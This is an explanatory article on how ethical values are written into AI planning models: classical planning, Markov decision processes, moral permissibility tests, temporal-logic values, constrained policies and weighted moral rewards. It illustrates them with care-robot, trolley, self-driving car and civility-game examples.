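# Ethical values in planning for autonomous systems: how planning models differ from real moral decisions

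## What is a planning model, and what does it simplify?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a course of action before a machine carries it out. The program uses a planning model, which is a formal description of a decision problem. The model specifies the possible situations (called states), the available actions, the effects of each action, and a goal or some other measure of success. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) lists search and rescue, space exploration and autonomous driving among the uses of such models.

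Some of these machines work among people, and their choices affect safety, health or privacy. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build respect for ethical values into those choices. A planner works only from its planning model, so it can respect a value only if the model includes it. A designer can include a value as a fact to track, an action to forbid, a goal to reach or a number to maximise, but the model leaves out any value that can't be expressed in one of these forms.

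### Classical planning

In classical planning, every action has one known effect. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) defines a classical planning model as a set of yes/no facts, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state assigns yes or no to every fact. Each action has a precondition, which is the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and an effect, which is the facts it changes. All other facts stay as they were. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action's precondition holds when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

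An invented example makes this concrete. A home-care robot looks after one person, and its model holds three yes/no facts:

- the person is at home, or out
- the person has taken today's medicine, or has not
- the person is well, or is not

Three facts with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The robot has three actions. It can phone the person, but only when the person is out, and the call brings the person home. It can offer the medicine, but only when the person is at home and has not yet taken it, and the person then takes it. It can also wait, which changes nothing. The goal is that the person has taken the medicine and is well.

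Suppose the person is out, well and without medicine at the start of the day. The planner lists the actions possible in that state, finds the state each one leads to, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. The shortest plan is to phone and then offer.

None of the model's three actions changes whether the person is well, so the person can neither fall ill nor recover. A search from any of the four states in which the person is unwell therefore fails, unless a designer adds an action such as "call the doctor".

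### Markov decision processes

Real people sometimes refuse their medicine. A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent this because it assigns probabilities to an action's possible effects instead of assuming a single known effect. It also replaces the all-or-nothing goal with numerical rewards. Nashed and colleagues write the four parts of an MDP as S, A, T and R. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s.

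The process is Markovian, meaning that only the present state and action matter, not how the machine got there. Rewards cannot express every ethical value, partly because of this restriction and partly because each reward must be a single number.

A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough because nobody can tell in advance which state will follow. The solution to an MDP is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, which is the average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

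The total reward also depends on the horizon and the discount factor. The horizon is the number of steps that count, which may be infinite. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². With an infinite horizon, a γ below 1 also keeps the total from growing without limit.

All of this comes together in the value equation. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted average value of the states to which that action may lead. In symbols:

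V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The best policy picks, in each state, the action that makes the bracket largest.

We can add made-up numbers to the hypothetical care robot example. The robot earns 10 points for each step at which the person is well and loses 1 point each time it offers medicine, because the offer is a nuisance. The person accepts an offer with probability 0.8. A person who has not taken the medicine by the end of a step falls ill with probability 0.3 and then stays ill, while a person who has taken it stays well.

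Say the person is at home, well and without medicine, and two steps remain. The second step is the last, so the robot waits and earns 10 if the person is well and 0 if not. At the first step, waiting earns 10, and the person stays well with probability 0.7. Offering earns 9, but the person then stays well with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 16.3 and offering is worth 9 + 0.9 × 9.4 = 17.46, so the robot offers.

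With γ at 0.4, the totals become 12.8 for waiting and 12.76 for offering, so the robot waits instead of offering the medicine. Its choice changes at a γ of about 0.42. The value of γ determines whether a small annoyance now outweighs a person's health a little later, even though it looks like a technical detail.

Classical planning is a special case of this model. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) expresses a classical planning problem as an MDP by making every effect certain and giving a reward of 1 for each step into a goal state and 0 for every other step. Once the MDP is solved, a state where the goal has not yet been reached has a value above zero exactly when some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal.

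In both models, the robot can tell which state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops this assumption. The robot uses its observations to estimate the probability of each state, and it chooses its action based on these probabilities, which are called its belief. For example, a robot that finds an empty pill box would have to weigh the chance that the person swallowed the pill against the chance that it went into the bin.

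### What the models assume

Textbooks and surveys list the assumptions behind planning models in slightly different ways. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) names six for classical planning, among them a finite set of states, a fully known starting point and actions with certain effects. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides to a textbook, adds that there is only one actor and that no events come from outside. Seven assumptions matter most for ethical decisions:

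1. The possible states are finite in number and known.
2. The agent (the machine that acts) observes the state fully.
3. The effects of actions are known.
4. The world changes only when the agent acts.
5. The goals are fixed.
6. Actions take no time.
7. Planning is over before acting begins.

A person facing a real decision has no list of states and must notice what matters, some of which becomes clear only late. None of the care robot's eight states records that the person in its care asked yesterday to stop the treatment. Anything the designers leave out, including bystanders and side effects, cannot influence the plan. Many planning languages also make the closed-world assumption that every fact about the world is either stated or follows from what is stated. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, consider this assumption reasonable for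 abstract planning but "hardly acceptable for acting".

Real decision makers also see only part of the situation, and often learn about it second-hand. They can usually find out more, but doing so has drawbacks, which may be moral. For example, the robot could settle the question of the pill by searching the person's bin, but this would intrude on their privacy.

An MDP assumes less about the effects of actions than classical planning does, but it still requires a full list of possible outcomes and the probability of each. In ordinary life, people often have no reliable probabilities for what an action will bring about. The 0.3 in the care-robot example was made up; for an actual patient, a doctor might give a wide range or decline to guess. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that most existing work in machine ethics either treats effects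 as certain or maximises expected utility, which is an average weighted by known probabilities.

The static-world assumption is the first to fail in a household, because other people act for their own reasons and respond to what the machine does. An MDP can include such events in the probabilities of each action's outcomes, as the care robot's model does with illness and refusal. The calculation then works, but it is easy to miss that the model represents a person's considered refusal as a chance failure, the same way it represents a slipping gripper.

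Goals can also change. Ghallab and colleagues describe a service robot that has been asked for coffee. The request can wait behind more urgent jobs, and it lapses if the person who made it leaves the building. They call a single goal or cost a simplified view of what motivates an agent, and would prefer several objectives, possibly in conflict, with changing priorities. In moral decisions, the goal itself is often in dispute. Before the planner starts, someone has already decided whether the robot should get the person to take the medicine or ensure that the person makes an informed choice about taking it.

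Classical models represent time only as the order of steps, whereas real actions take time, overlap with other events, and can stop halfway. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) points out that a goal in such a model cannot have a deadline or hold for a limited period. The care robot's model, as described, therefore cannot represent the goal of giving medicine between eight and nine.

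Planning models also separate deciding from acting, whereas people mostly decide a little, act, look at the result, and decide again. A classical planner finishes its plan before execution begins. A policy is more flexible because it covers every listed state in advance, but it gives no guidance in a state that nobody listed.

Researchers have built models that relax each of these seven assumptions, but relaxing them all at once is harder. For example, temporal planning gives actions a duration, and POMDPs drop the assumption of full observation.

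### Why modellers accept the assumptions

Computation is the most obvious reason. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied classical planning with yes/no facts in STRIPS, the formalism from which modern planning languages descend. He proved that merely deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. All known methods for solving them can take exponentially long in the worst case.

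The proof that planning belongs to PSPACE shows why planning can take so long. With n facts, a shortest plan may have nearly 2ⁿ steps, too many to store. A program can instead try every state as a possible midpoint, check each half of the plan in the same way, and keep halving. It holds only a few states in memory at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of combinations.

Bylander found the problem just as hard when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes tractable only under severe restrictions, such as when actions have no preconditions. Under that restriction, the care robot could hand a pill to somebody who is out. These results assume full knowledge and actions whose effects are certain. Nau notes that they are worst-case results and that typical problems are often much easier.

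Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that known methods solve fully observed MDPs in time polynomial in the number of states. This doesn't show that MDPs are easier than the problems Bylander studied, because he measured against the number of facts and actions, and each added yes/no fact doubles the number of states. Three facts give 8 states, and thirty give more than a billion.

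Without full observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every state is listed explicitly. Accepting a nearly optimal policy does not remove the difficulty. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a controller for such a problem cannot have both a performance guarantee and efficient computation unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false.

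A simple model also makes guarantees possible. Krarup and colleagues let a designer mark some actions as morally bad and remove them from the list of available actions. They state as a formal property that every plan found for the reduced model is also a plan for the original one and respects the prohibition. Test drives and field trials cannot establish this much. However, the guarantee covers only the model. If offering medicine can frighten a confused person and the model omits this, a plan that satisfies the guarantee can still frighten that person.

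Somebody also has to write the model. A full table of probabilities for the care robot has 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 entries, and with ten facts and the same three actions it would have over three million. Preconditions and effects reduce most of this to a few lines. Nau points out that a standard format also saves work, because the same algorithms work for every problem written in it, while a custom model needs its own algorithms.

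Simplifying a model to save labour can hurt people. Nashed and colleagues imagine a power company whose planner sets prices and cuts off neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. If the model includes only a high and a low price, customers may pay more than necessary on days when a normal price would have been best. If it groups neighbourhoods together, some households lose power that they could have kept. A more detailed model would fix both problems, but it takes more work to build and solve.

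Nau's rule of thumb is that a broken assumption is tolerable if the resulting prediction errors are infrequent and don't have severe consequences. The rule works well enough in a warehouse. When a system gives medication to a patient, the second condition matters far more than the first, because even one double dose can cause serious harm.

### Small worlds

The worry that a simplified model may mislead predates robots. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a rational person's choices amount to maximising expected utility, the same principle that an MDP applies to rewards. He meant the theory for "small worlds", coarse descriptions in which each state stands for a set of states of the "grand world", the description that would leave out nothing relevant.

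Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones, and *Making decisions in large worlds* repeats them. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, but a large world has bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that Savage's modern followers routinely do so.

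The care robot's eight states are a small world in this sense. The state "has not taken the medicine" covers people who forgot, people who feel sick and people who decided against taking it. Offering the medicine again helps the first group, may harm the second and disregards the decision of the third. When one state combines situations that require different actions, the best policy for that state can be wrong in every case where it matters, and no amount of computation within the small world will reveal the error.

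In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats small worlds as things that people construct, and an expected utility analysis as an argument from analogy, which compares the decision at hand to a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance. The analogy may not convince, and in some cases other arguments do better. This seems the sounder way to treat a planning model. The designers of a care robot would then have to defend the claim that medicine and refusal in this household are enough like a game with known odds.

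### Planning without acting

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, who have written textbooks on planning, made a related criticism of their own field in 2014. They argued that the purpose of planning is to act, yet researchers had produced "numerous planners, but very few actors", where an actor is a complete system that carries out its decisions in the world. They said research had focused on searching abstract models faster and had neglected how well those models predict what will happen. They considered this a main cause of the modest use of planning in practice.

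Their examples show how much an abstract action leaves out. "Open the door" is one step in a plan, but a robot has to find the door and its handle, work out which way the door opens, grasp and turn the handle, and move its arm and base together. If the door sticks, the robot has to find out whether it is locked or blocked.

Ghallab and colleagues consider it sensible to leave gaps in a plan as long as the harm from possible mistakes is less than the burden of further modelling, information gathering and planning. For example, a traveller from Trento to Canberra can book the long flight early, leave lunch at Milan airport undecided, and plan again if a delay in Hong Kong makes them miss the last connection.

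They proposed that systems should plan continually and at several levels of detail, filling in the details of each abstract step when they reach it. Nau's slides contain simple procedures of this kind. In one, the system observes the world, makes a plan, carries out only the first action, and then observes and plans again. It can handle surprises this way, although the world may change again while it is still computing a plan.

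The 2014 position paper relies on two worked examples and its authors' knowledge of the field, and it offers no measurements. The field has also changed since then, and a recent textbook by the same three authors covers planning, acting and learning together. Still, the paper's point about abstract actions matters for ethics beyond what the paper claimed. "Offer the medicine" can mean a friendly question or the tenth interruption of the morning. Much of what a decent carer would attend to is in how the step is done, which is a finer level of detail than the plan describes.

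### Four moral theories

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Most of the terms used to discuss what a planner should respect come from four such theories.

Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces, counting everyone affected equally. They would judge the care robot's plan by how well people fare as a result.

Deontology holds that some duties and prohibitions bind us even when breaking them would lead to better results. A deontologist could object to a robot that hides the pill in the person's tea, no matter how much healthier the person ends up.

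In virtue ethics, moral judgement starts from character and from what an honest, kind or courageous person would do in the circumstances. Motives and settled habits matter, so two identical acts may deserve different judgements.

Contractualism, in its best-known modern form, holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint is weighed separately, so small conveniences to many people do not add up to outweigh a serious harm to one person.

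Some of these theories fit a planning model better than others. Krarup and colleagues easily turn the first two into tests. A plan passes the utilitarian test if no reachable state is better than its final state, and the deontological test if it contains no inherently bad action. These tests evaluate states and actions, which a planning model represents. The model does not represent the agent's character or the reasons a particular person might have to object.

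## How are ethical values written into planning models?

Researchers have put ethical values into planning models in four main ways. They score actions and facts as good or bad and judge the finished plan, write values as formulas about the whole course of events, restrict the policies a planner may choose, or add a moral reward to the reward for the task. The choice of method affects which values a designer can express and what any resulting guarantee covers.

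### Judging finished plans

Krarup and colleagues' tests for utilitarianism and deontology match definitions in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), which shares an author with their paper. The earlier paper defines six tests for classical planning, including these two. The tests apply to whole plans because judging each step alone can mislead. A utilitarian who checked every step separately would reject one that makes things temporarily worse, even if a much better result depends on it.

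Their version extends classical planning by allowing events to happen at set times regardless of what the agent does. The world can therefore change by itself, but only on a timetable in the model. The effects of actions remain certain, and the agent still knows everything about its starting point.

A designer gives each action and each fact a number, which is positive for good, negative for bad and zero for neutral. The value of a state is the sum of the numbers of the facts that hold in it. An action's number doesn't have to agree with those of its effects, because a deontologist judges the act itself. With these numbers, a plan passes the deontological test if none of its actions is negative, and the utilitarian test if no reachable state has a higher value than its final one. It passes the other four tests under these conditions:

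- **Do no harm:** every bad fact in the final state would still hold if the agent had skipped any one or more of the plan's actions.
- **Asimovian principle:** no alternative plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in the final state. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may neither cause harm nor allow it through inaction.
- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave the goal unmet.
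- **Double effect:** the plan passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, and the final state has a value above zero.

Lindner and colleagues applied the tests to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Their model assigns +5 if the five live and −5 if they die, and +1 if the man lives and −1 if he dies. Pulling the lever is neutral, and the goal is for the five to live.

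The plan's only action is to pull the lever. Its final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing leads to a state worth 1 − 5 = −4. The plan passes the utilitarian test because 4 is the best reachable value, and it passes the deontological test because the action itself has a value of zero. It fails "do no harm" because the man would have lived if the bystander had done nothing. It passes the test for instrumental harm because the five are safe once the trolley has changed tracks, so deleting the man's death from the model would not endanger them.

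In a second version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The totals are the same as in the first version, but the designers gave pushing a value of −1. The man's death is a means to the goal, because the trolley will hit the five unless his body is on the track. The table compares both plans with doing nothing and gives the complexity of each test.

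| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing | Complexity of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | pass | fail | pass | polynomial |
| Utilitarianism | pass | pass | fail | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | fail | fail | pass | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | fail | fail | fail | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | pass | fail | pass | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | pass | fail | fail | co-NP-complete |

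The deontological test is quick because a program only has to read the number assigned to each action in the plan. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests require the program to consider everything the agent could have done instead, so judging a plan by either test is as hard as finding one.

The three co-NP-complete tests fall in between. If a plan fails "do no harm", a short proof can be given by listing a set of actions that the agent could have skipped to avoid the harm. Finding that set may mean trying every combination, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million. Checking actions one at a time is not enough. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this for means and ends with a plan that switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting either action leaves the object visible, so only deleting both shows that lighting the room was the means.

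The footbridge verdicts depend on the designer's numbers to different degrees. Pushing fails the deontological test only because the designer gave it a value of −1. If that value were zero, the plan would pass that test but still fail double effect, because the program works out from the model's causes and effects that the death is a means. The designer does not enter that finding directly, but the double effect test still relies on the designer to mark the death as bad.

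All the tests that involve harm check only the final state. If a care robot frightens someone at noon and the person is calm again by evening, the fright does not count. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a designer who objects to this can add a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true permanently.

### Values as formulas over time

Temporal logic can express such a value without a permanent marker. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write values in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. Its operators include G ("at every point from now on"), F ("at some point"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). A program simulates a plan, records the sequence of states, and checks each formula against it. A harm still counts after someone has undone it, because the formula covers the whole sequence.

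Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which always works but causes a delay. It can also sound a loud horn, which works at once but annoys the person and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Once the way is clear, it can move to its destination. The robot's most important value is:

G ¬dangerous

The sign ¬ means "not", so the formula requires that the robot never does anything dangerous. A second value, G ¬annoyed, requires that it never annoys anyone. The robot also has two desires: to reach its destination (F destination) and to do so without delay (F (destination ∧ ¬delayed), where ∧ means "and").

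These requirements can conflict, so the designer ranks them by priority. Plans are then compared lexicographically, so a lower level counts only when all higher levels are tied. Suppose the robot is far from the theatre and the order is danger, annoyance, desires. Both "ask, then move" and "horn, then move" avoid danger, so they tie at the top level. Asking annoys nobody, so "ask, then move" wins at the second level and the delay is not considered.

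The designer can change the result by ranking the robot's desires higher or lower. Grandi and colleagues call the rank of these desires the robot's degree of morality. If a surgeon needs the blood urgently, the designer can rank the desires above annoyance, and the robot then sounds the horn. Near the theatre, the robot asks even when the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger still comes first. The researchers recommend never ranking this robot's desires above the top level.

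A level can contain several values, and plans can be compared within it in two ways. One is to count how many values each plan satisfies. The other is to rank one plan above another only if it satisfies all the same values and at least one more, which leaves some pairs of plans unranked. Neither works well if a designer puts unequal values on the same level. For example, if "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" share a level and the robot can satisfy only one of them, neither method ranks the plan that avoids killing above the plan that closes the door.

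Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, even with complicated formulas. Deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a better plan exists within a given length. Grandi and colleagues conclude that a robot often may not be able to guarantee that it has found a best plan. It can still explain why it preferred its plan to a suggested alternative, because a single value or set of values always decides the comparison. In the hospital, this explanation could be as short as "the horn would have annoyed you".

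Temporal formulas work well for values that depend on the order of events. If the care robot's model included refusals, a designer could write G (refused → G ¬offered), meaning that the robot never offers the medicine again after a refusal. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that values that come in degrees are harder to express. For example, a horn that startles one visitor violates G ¬annoyed just as much as a horn that wakes an entire ward.

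The model also keeps most of the assumptions of classical planning, including that the effects of actions are certain, so everyone the robot asks to move does so. The paper contains proofs and this worked example, and leaves trials on robots to future work.

### Moral constraints on a policy

Unlike either of these methods, an MDP can represent a person who might refuse to move, but the value then has to apply to a policy instead of a plan. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, identifies two common ways to do this, a separate ethical reward and a constraint on unethical behaviour.

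Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) use a constraint to represent ethical values in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They object to changing the reward function directly because a small change in the numbers can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and because a single number mixes the task with the ethics, which may have no common unit.

The system has three separate parts. An ordinary MDP describes the task. An "ethical context" holds the information needed for moral judgement, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle, written ρ (rho), classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The planner then looks for the moral policy with the highest expected total reward.

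Trying every policy would take too long, so Svegliato and colleagues turn the search into a linear program. This is a problem in which the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are weighted sums, and standard software can solve it. The unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by γ. If an agent is certain to take an action at its first and third steps and at no other time, and γ is 0.9, the occupancy is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The linear program is:

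maximise Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation requires the expected visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The policy follows from the occupancies the program finds. If the agent takes one action in three quarters of its expected visits to a state, the policy chooses that action there with probability 0.75.

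The moral principle enters as additional constraints on the occupancies. Svegliato and colleagues give three examples, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory** holds that acts are right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids them. In the model, a designer lists forbidden states, and any action that could lead to one gets an occupancy of zero.
- **Prima facie duties** are several basic duties that can conflict, none of them absolute. The designer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty and a tolerance τ (tau), and the expected total penalty must not exceed τ.
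- **Virtue ethics** becomes imitation. The designer supplies examples of a virtuous person's behaviour, and the agent may take an action in a state only if the person took the same action in that state.

These constraints are linear, so the problem remains a linear program. The approach also allows nonlinear principles, which Svegliato and colleagues suggest for utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. These principles need nonlinear solvers, and the paper does not develop them. If no policy satisfies the chosen ethical principle, the problem has no solution and the developers have to reconsider the task or the ethical context.

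The constraint applies to the policy as a whole. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an ethical governor, a component that approves or blocks each action individually. A governor can stop a car from speeding at a given moment, but it does not plan ahead to choose a route where there is less reason to speed.

The method was tested on a simulated self-driving car in a small city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. Each time the car turns onto a road, it finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then chooses to drive at the limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. The reward depends only on travel time, so a car with no ethical framework takes the fastest route and speeds all the way.

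Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of task value that the constraint causes in any state. The table gives this loss for three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

| Framework and setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
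| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue: cautious examples that also avoid highways and busy places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The price rises with more forbidden states and falls with more tolerance. It is highest when the car must also avoid highways, the school and the college. These restrictions nearly double the cost of the second journey. On one journey shown in the paper, this car takes five roads, while the others take three.

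Two rows of the table are identical, although one is for divine command theory and the other for virtue ethics. The cautious examples used for virtue ethics show normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. The longer list of forbidden states used for divine command theory allows the same two choices. It also allows low speed in light traffic, but that only wastes time. In this model, the two theories differ only in whether the designer lists what the car must avoid or what it may do. The model leaves out the virtuous driver's reasons for slowing down and the divine being's authority. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks may not capture all the nuances of the theories.

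In the duties framework, the tolerance is the amount of neglect the designer allows. Careful driving takes longer, so the best policy uses the full tolerance. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road when traffic is light. The decision is random because the tolerance is enough for some speeding there but not for speeding every time.

The budget is also an average. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that objectives based on expected totals let good episodes make up for a bad one, and that no quantity linear in the occupancies can show whether this has happened. A limit of one violation per journey on average would allow ten violations on one journey if nine others had none, so it would do little to protect the passengers and pedestrians on that journey.

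Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert had to make a car follow two rules. It could speed in light traffic or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic an average of at most once per journey, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. The experts did this once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties framework, in random order.

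Every policy built with the framework was optimal for the task and satisfied the rules, except for one violation. Most policies built by changing the reward function either broke the rules to save time or were slower than necessary. The framework also took less time, with a mean of 24 minutes compared with 45 for changing the reward function.

The study had seven participants, too few to say much about the size of the time difference. The task also suited the framework, because rules in the framework are written as limits on expected totals, and "at most once in expectation" is already such a limit. For a rule such as "drive considerately near the school", the experts would have had to decide what counts as a violation before they could use either method. The study does show that experienced people make mistakes when they try to express a fairly simple rule through reward numbers alone.

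When stakeholders disagree about ethics, Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring a policy to satisfy several ethical frameworks at once, though this makes it more likely that no policy qualifies. Kolker and colleagues' multi-moral MDP is another way to include several moral theories in one model.

### Moral rewards added to the task reward

The user study is evidence that people choose reward numbers badly by hand, and an alternative is to calculate them. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, put the moral value in the reward function and prove when this is certain to work. Their method is for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards instead of calculating it from a model.

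One approach starts with a multi-objective Markov decision process (MDP), which gives several separate rewards at each step. R₀ is the reward for the agent's own task. R_N is zero or negative and punishes violations of norms. R_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions. The definition of ethical behaviour keeps R_N and R_E separate so that an agent can't offset violations with praiseworthy actions.

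An ethical policy, in their definition, achieves the highest possible expected total of R_N and also the highest possible expected total of R_E. An ethical-optimal policy is the one that does best at the task among all ethical policies. An ordinary learning algorithm needs one reward, so they use scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

R = R₀ + w (R_N + R_E)

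The weight w sets how many task points a moral point is worth. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the search for a suitable weight the ethical embedding problem. They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

The proof compares the best ethical policy with each unethical policy that earns more task points. The unethical policy must have a lower moral total, so raising w lowers its score relative to the ethical policy's, and at some weight it falls behind. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so one of these weights is the largest, and any w above it puts all the unethical ones behind the best ethical policy.

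To find the weight w, their algorithm first computes part of the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights. It picks out the ethical-optimal policies from this set and calculates how large w must be for them to score higher than the others. The first step takes most of the time, on the order of n log n times as long as solving an ordinary MDP of the same size, where n is the number of policies in the hull.

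Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a small game about civility. Two agents are walking to their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the one on the left. This agent gets 20 points at its destination and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. It loses 10 moral points if it throws the garbage at the other agent and gains 10 if it puts the garbage in a bin. Three policies are best for some weight:

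| Policy | Task total | Norm total | Praise total | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Moves the garbage without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The upper threshold comes from comparing the last two policies. The civil policy scores 0.59 + 2.4w, which exceeds 2.27 when w is above 0.7. The researchers therefore set w to 0.71 and trained an agent in the game with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The agent learned to take the garbage to the bin on the way to its destination.

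A weight of 0.71 leaves little room for error. At that weight, the civil policy is worth about 2.29 and the policy that merely avoids hitting anyone is worth 2.27, a difference of about one per cent. An agent that learns an almost optimal policy could easily end up with the second one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which develops an approach based on moral reasons, says the guarantee holds only if the learned policy approximates the optimal one well enough. A designer worried about imperfect learning would choose a weight larger than the minimum that works.

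The threshold also depends on the scale of the task reward. If the designers multiplied all the task points by ten, w would have to exceed 7 instead of 0.7. Anyone who changes the task reward has to recalculate the weight, or the guarantee may no longer hold.

Once the weight is large enough, the sum acts as a lexicographic ordering in which any moral improvement available in the model takes priority over any gain in the task. In the civility game, the agent gives up 87% of the task value it could have had if it had thrown the garbage at the other agent. Most of us would accept the part of this loss that prevents someone from being hit. The rest, from 2.27 down to 0.59, comes from taking the garbage to the bin, which the designers classed as praiseworthy but not as a duty. The definition of an ethical policy ignores the difference between the two, so an agent that breaks no norm but doesn't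 take the garbage to the bin counts as unethical.

The theorem applies only if an ethical policy exists, meaning one that does as well as possible on both norms and praise. If the only way to reach the bin led through someone's garden, and a norm forbade entering it, no policy would achieve both and the theorem would not apply. A policy that breaks a norm can still count as ethical, as long as every other policy does at least as badly.

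Later papers change the number of moral rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a single reward for following norms, so norms and praise can no longer conflict. It states a similar result, that a sufficient weight exists if an ethical policy exists. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from one moral value to several.

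The method keeps the MDP's assumptions of listed states and a fixed reward function. The designer must know the probabilities of outcomes, even though the learning agent doesn't need to, because the algorithm that finds the weight requires the full model. The guarantee doesn't cover training, when the agent may throw garbage at people many times before it learns to stop.

### What people have to supply by hand

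All four methods automate a calculation that comes after the main moral judgements. The table separates the two.

| Method | What a person supplies | What the program works out |
|---|---|---|
| Judging finished plans | a moral number for every action and fact, and the choice of principle | whether a plan passes |
| Formulas over time | the values as formulas, their order of priority, and the place of the robot's own goals in that order | which of two plans ranks higher |
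| Constraint on the policy | forbidden states, or duties with penalties and a tolerance, or examples of virtuous behaviour | the best policy that satisfies the constraint |
| Added moral reward | which actions break a norm or deserve praise, and how many points each is worth | the weight of the moral rewards |

Writing the planning model also involves moral judgements. In the hospital example, the values include avoiding danger in general, but the rule that a horn is dangerous near the operating theatre is part of the action's description. If the person describing the horn doesn't know that noise can disturb a surgeon, the robot will sound the horn outside the theatre and still satisfy all its values.

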